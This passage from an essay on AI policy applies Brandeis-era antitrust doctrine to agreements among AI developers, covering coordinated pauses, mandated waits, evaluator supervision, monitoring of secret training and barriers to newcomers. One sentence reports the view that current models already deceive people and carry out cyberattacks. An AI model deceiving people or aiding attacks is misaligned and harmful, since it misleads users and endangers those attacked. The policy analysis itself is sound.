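The hardest condition for a pause to meet is that the group must not dominate its industry. A dozen small mills that share their costs can help one another whatever the rest of the industry does, but a pause among a dozen small AI developers would achieve almost nothing, because the leaders would continue development. A useful pause has to include nearly every company at the frontier, which is the kind of group that Brandeis's 30 percent threshold was meant to catch.

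On the size reading, the tradition would therefore reject a pause, much as Brandeis dismissed talk of "cooperation" among Morgan and the other big banks. One argument for accepting a pause is that it keeps developers as separate companies, whereas developers that can't agree to pause might combine instead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. On the size reading, such assistance could be worse than a temporary pause.

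A fixed wait restricts output much less than a pause, but its effect depends on what the developer may do while it waits. Suppose a developer uses each model to help build the next, and each takes 120 days to build. If it waits 60 days only before selling a model, every model reaches customers 60 days late, but the developer still releases three a year. If it also waits 60 days before using the model to build the next one, the cycle takes 180 days and it releases only two a year.

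Amodei's November essay proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. A wait that Congress requires, or that one company adopts alone, is not an agreement among competitors. The same wait would be much harder to defend if four companies agreed on its length.

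Supervision is also difficult. Amodei compared the outside evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator from a private organization such as METR can report a broken promise but can't fine anyone. The codes of 1933 had legal force, but they also shielded firms from antitrust suits. A better supervisor would be able to punish members without protecting them from those suits.

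It would also help if a second agency could disagree with the first, as the Justice Department did when it sued the bolt makers the FTC had encouraged. That safeguard is weaker now. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, so the check on such agreements now depends more on cases like *Buist*.

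The small developers' pool is the easiest case for both readings. It resembles the printers' sharing of cost figures, and it fits the neo-Brandeisian argument for giving coordination rights to weaker parties. The pool could also let its members bargain jointly with the cloud companies that sell them computing power. But the size of a company is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. If the small developers agreed to skip an expensive test, people outside the industry might be in as much danger as if a large one had skipped it, and Brandeis's concern for small firms does not address that problem.

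### Protecting members and protecting outsiders

Brandeis's associations existed to help their members, and if a cost worksheet was useless, printers stopped filling it in. Safety agreements are supposed to protect people outside the group, who have no vote in it and can't easily tell whether an agreement works. The members may be happy with one that doesn't.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible reason to coordinate, but it also makes the agreement suspicious. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from subscriptions and spends $80 million of it on training the next model. If it stops training alone, it saves the $80 million but loses customers to better models. If all its rivals stop too, it also keeps its customers.

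A supervisor could therefore ask how the developer used the $80 million it saved. If it spent the money on safety research, the pause probably served its stated purpose. If it kept the money as profit, the pause worked like a cartel, whatever the members intended. An agreement could require members to spend their savings on safety and to let an auditor check that they did.

AI developers do not yet have a complete safeguard like the stove foundries' $5 guard, so a pause is more like closing the foundries until someone invents the guard. In a year without stoves, buyers would lose $1.8 million in benefits and the neighbours would avoid $1.8 million in fire damage. Leaving aside the cost of idle foundries, the town as a whole would be no better or worse off.

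The pause benefits the town only if it leads to the guard being invented sooner. With guards, buyers gain about $1.5 million a year and there are no fires, so the town gains about $1.5 million for each year by which the pause hastens the invention. Amodei makes a similar point about AI. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can study models that already deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. Neither Brandeis's conditions nor a court's usual evidence on prices and output can test this claim about research.

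### Monitoring

A pause depends on each developer knowing that the others have stopped, and cartels depend on the same kind of knowledge. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire", because the promises, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause work also prove that the companies have an agreement.

A pause needs even quicker detection than a cartel. In the model used earlier for the hardwood mills, four equal firms can hold a cartel price even if they take 28 weeks to notice a price cut (with *d* = 0.99), because they can then punish the cheat with a price war. But a developer that trains in secret for 28 weeks ends up with a better model, which its rivals can't take away. Inspectors therefore have to catch it before the training run is finished.

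Inspectors who can work that fast will see a great deal, including how much computing power a company is using and what it plans to build. Competitors would learn far too much if they received this information directly. Combining the figures, as the flooring makers did, wouldn't be enough either, because a total without names can't show which developer has broken its promise.

An independent evaluator can solve part of this problem. It could see everything inside each company and tell the others only whether that company had complied. Evaluators also don't need information about prices or customers to find out whether a company is training a model, so the agreement could forbid them to collect it. Release dates are harder to conceal. If the evaluator announces that a company has passed its tests, rivals may guess that a new product is coming, though they will all get the same hint if the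 announcement is public.

### Newcomers

If a pause binds only the leading developers, a newcomer six months behind may catch up during a six-month pause. This is good for competition but bad for safety if the newcomer then builds the model the leaders were afraid to build. Lifland and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller than it seems in China's case, because Chinese companies that copy or steal American models would have less capable models to work from. That could slow those companies down, but a company that does its own research could still overtake the leaders.

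If the government applies the pause to everyone, the safety problem is smaller, but the leaders keep their lead. A newcomer's models can reach the capability limit but can't pass those of the companies already there. Required tests can also keep out smaller companies. A $10 million evaluation costs 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $50 million.

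The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. The comparison is fair if the largest developers write the tests, but weaker if a public body writes them, pays small companies' testing costs, and requires the expensive tests only for models above a high capability threshold.

The large companies could also impose a pause on outsiders without a law. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to other developers, so if they joined a pause, they could refuse to supply anyone who kept training, as the Ticino road builders did with asphalt. The separation that the AI Now Institute suggests would remove most of their ability to do this. As long as they have that ability, Brandeis's rule against coercion would require members of a pause to keep selling computing power to outsiders unless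 a public authority ordered them to stop.
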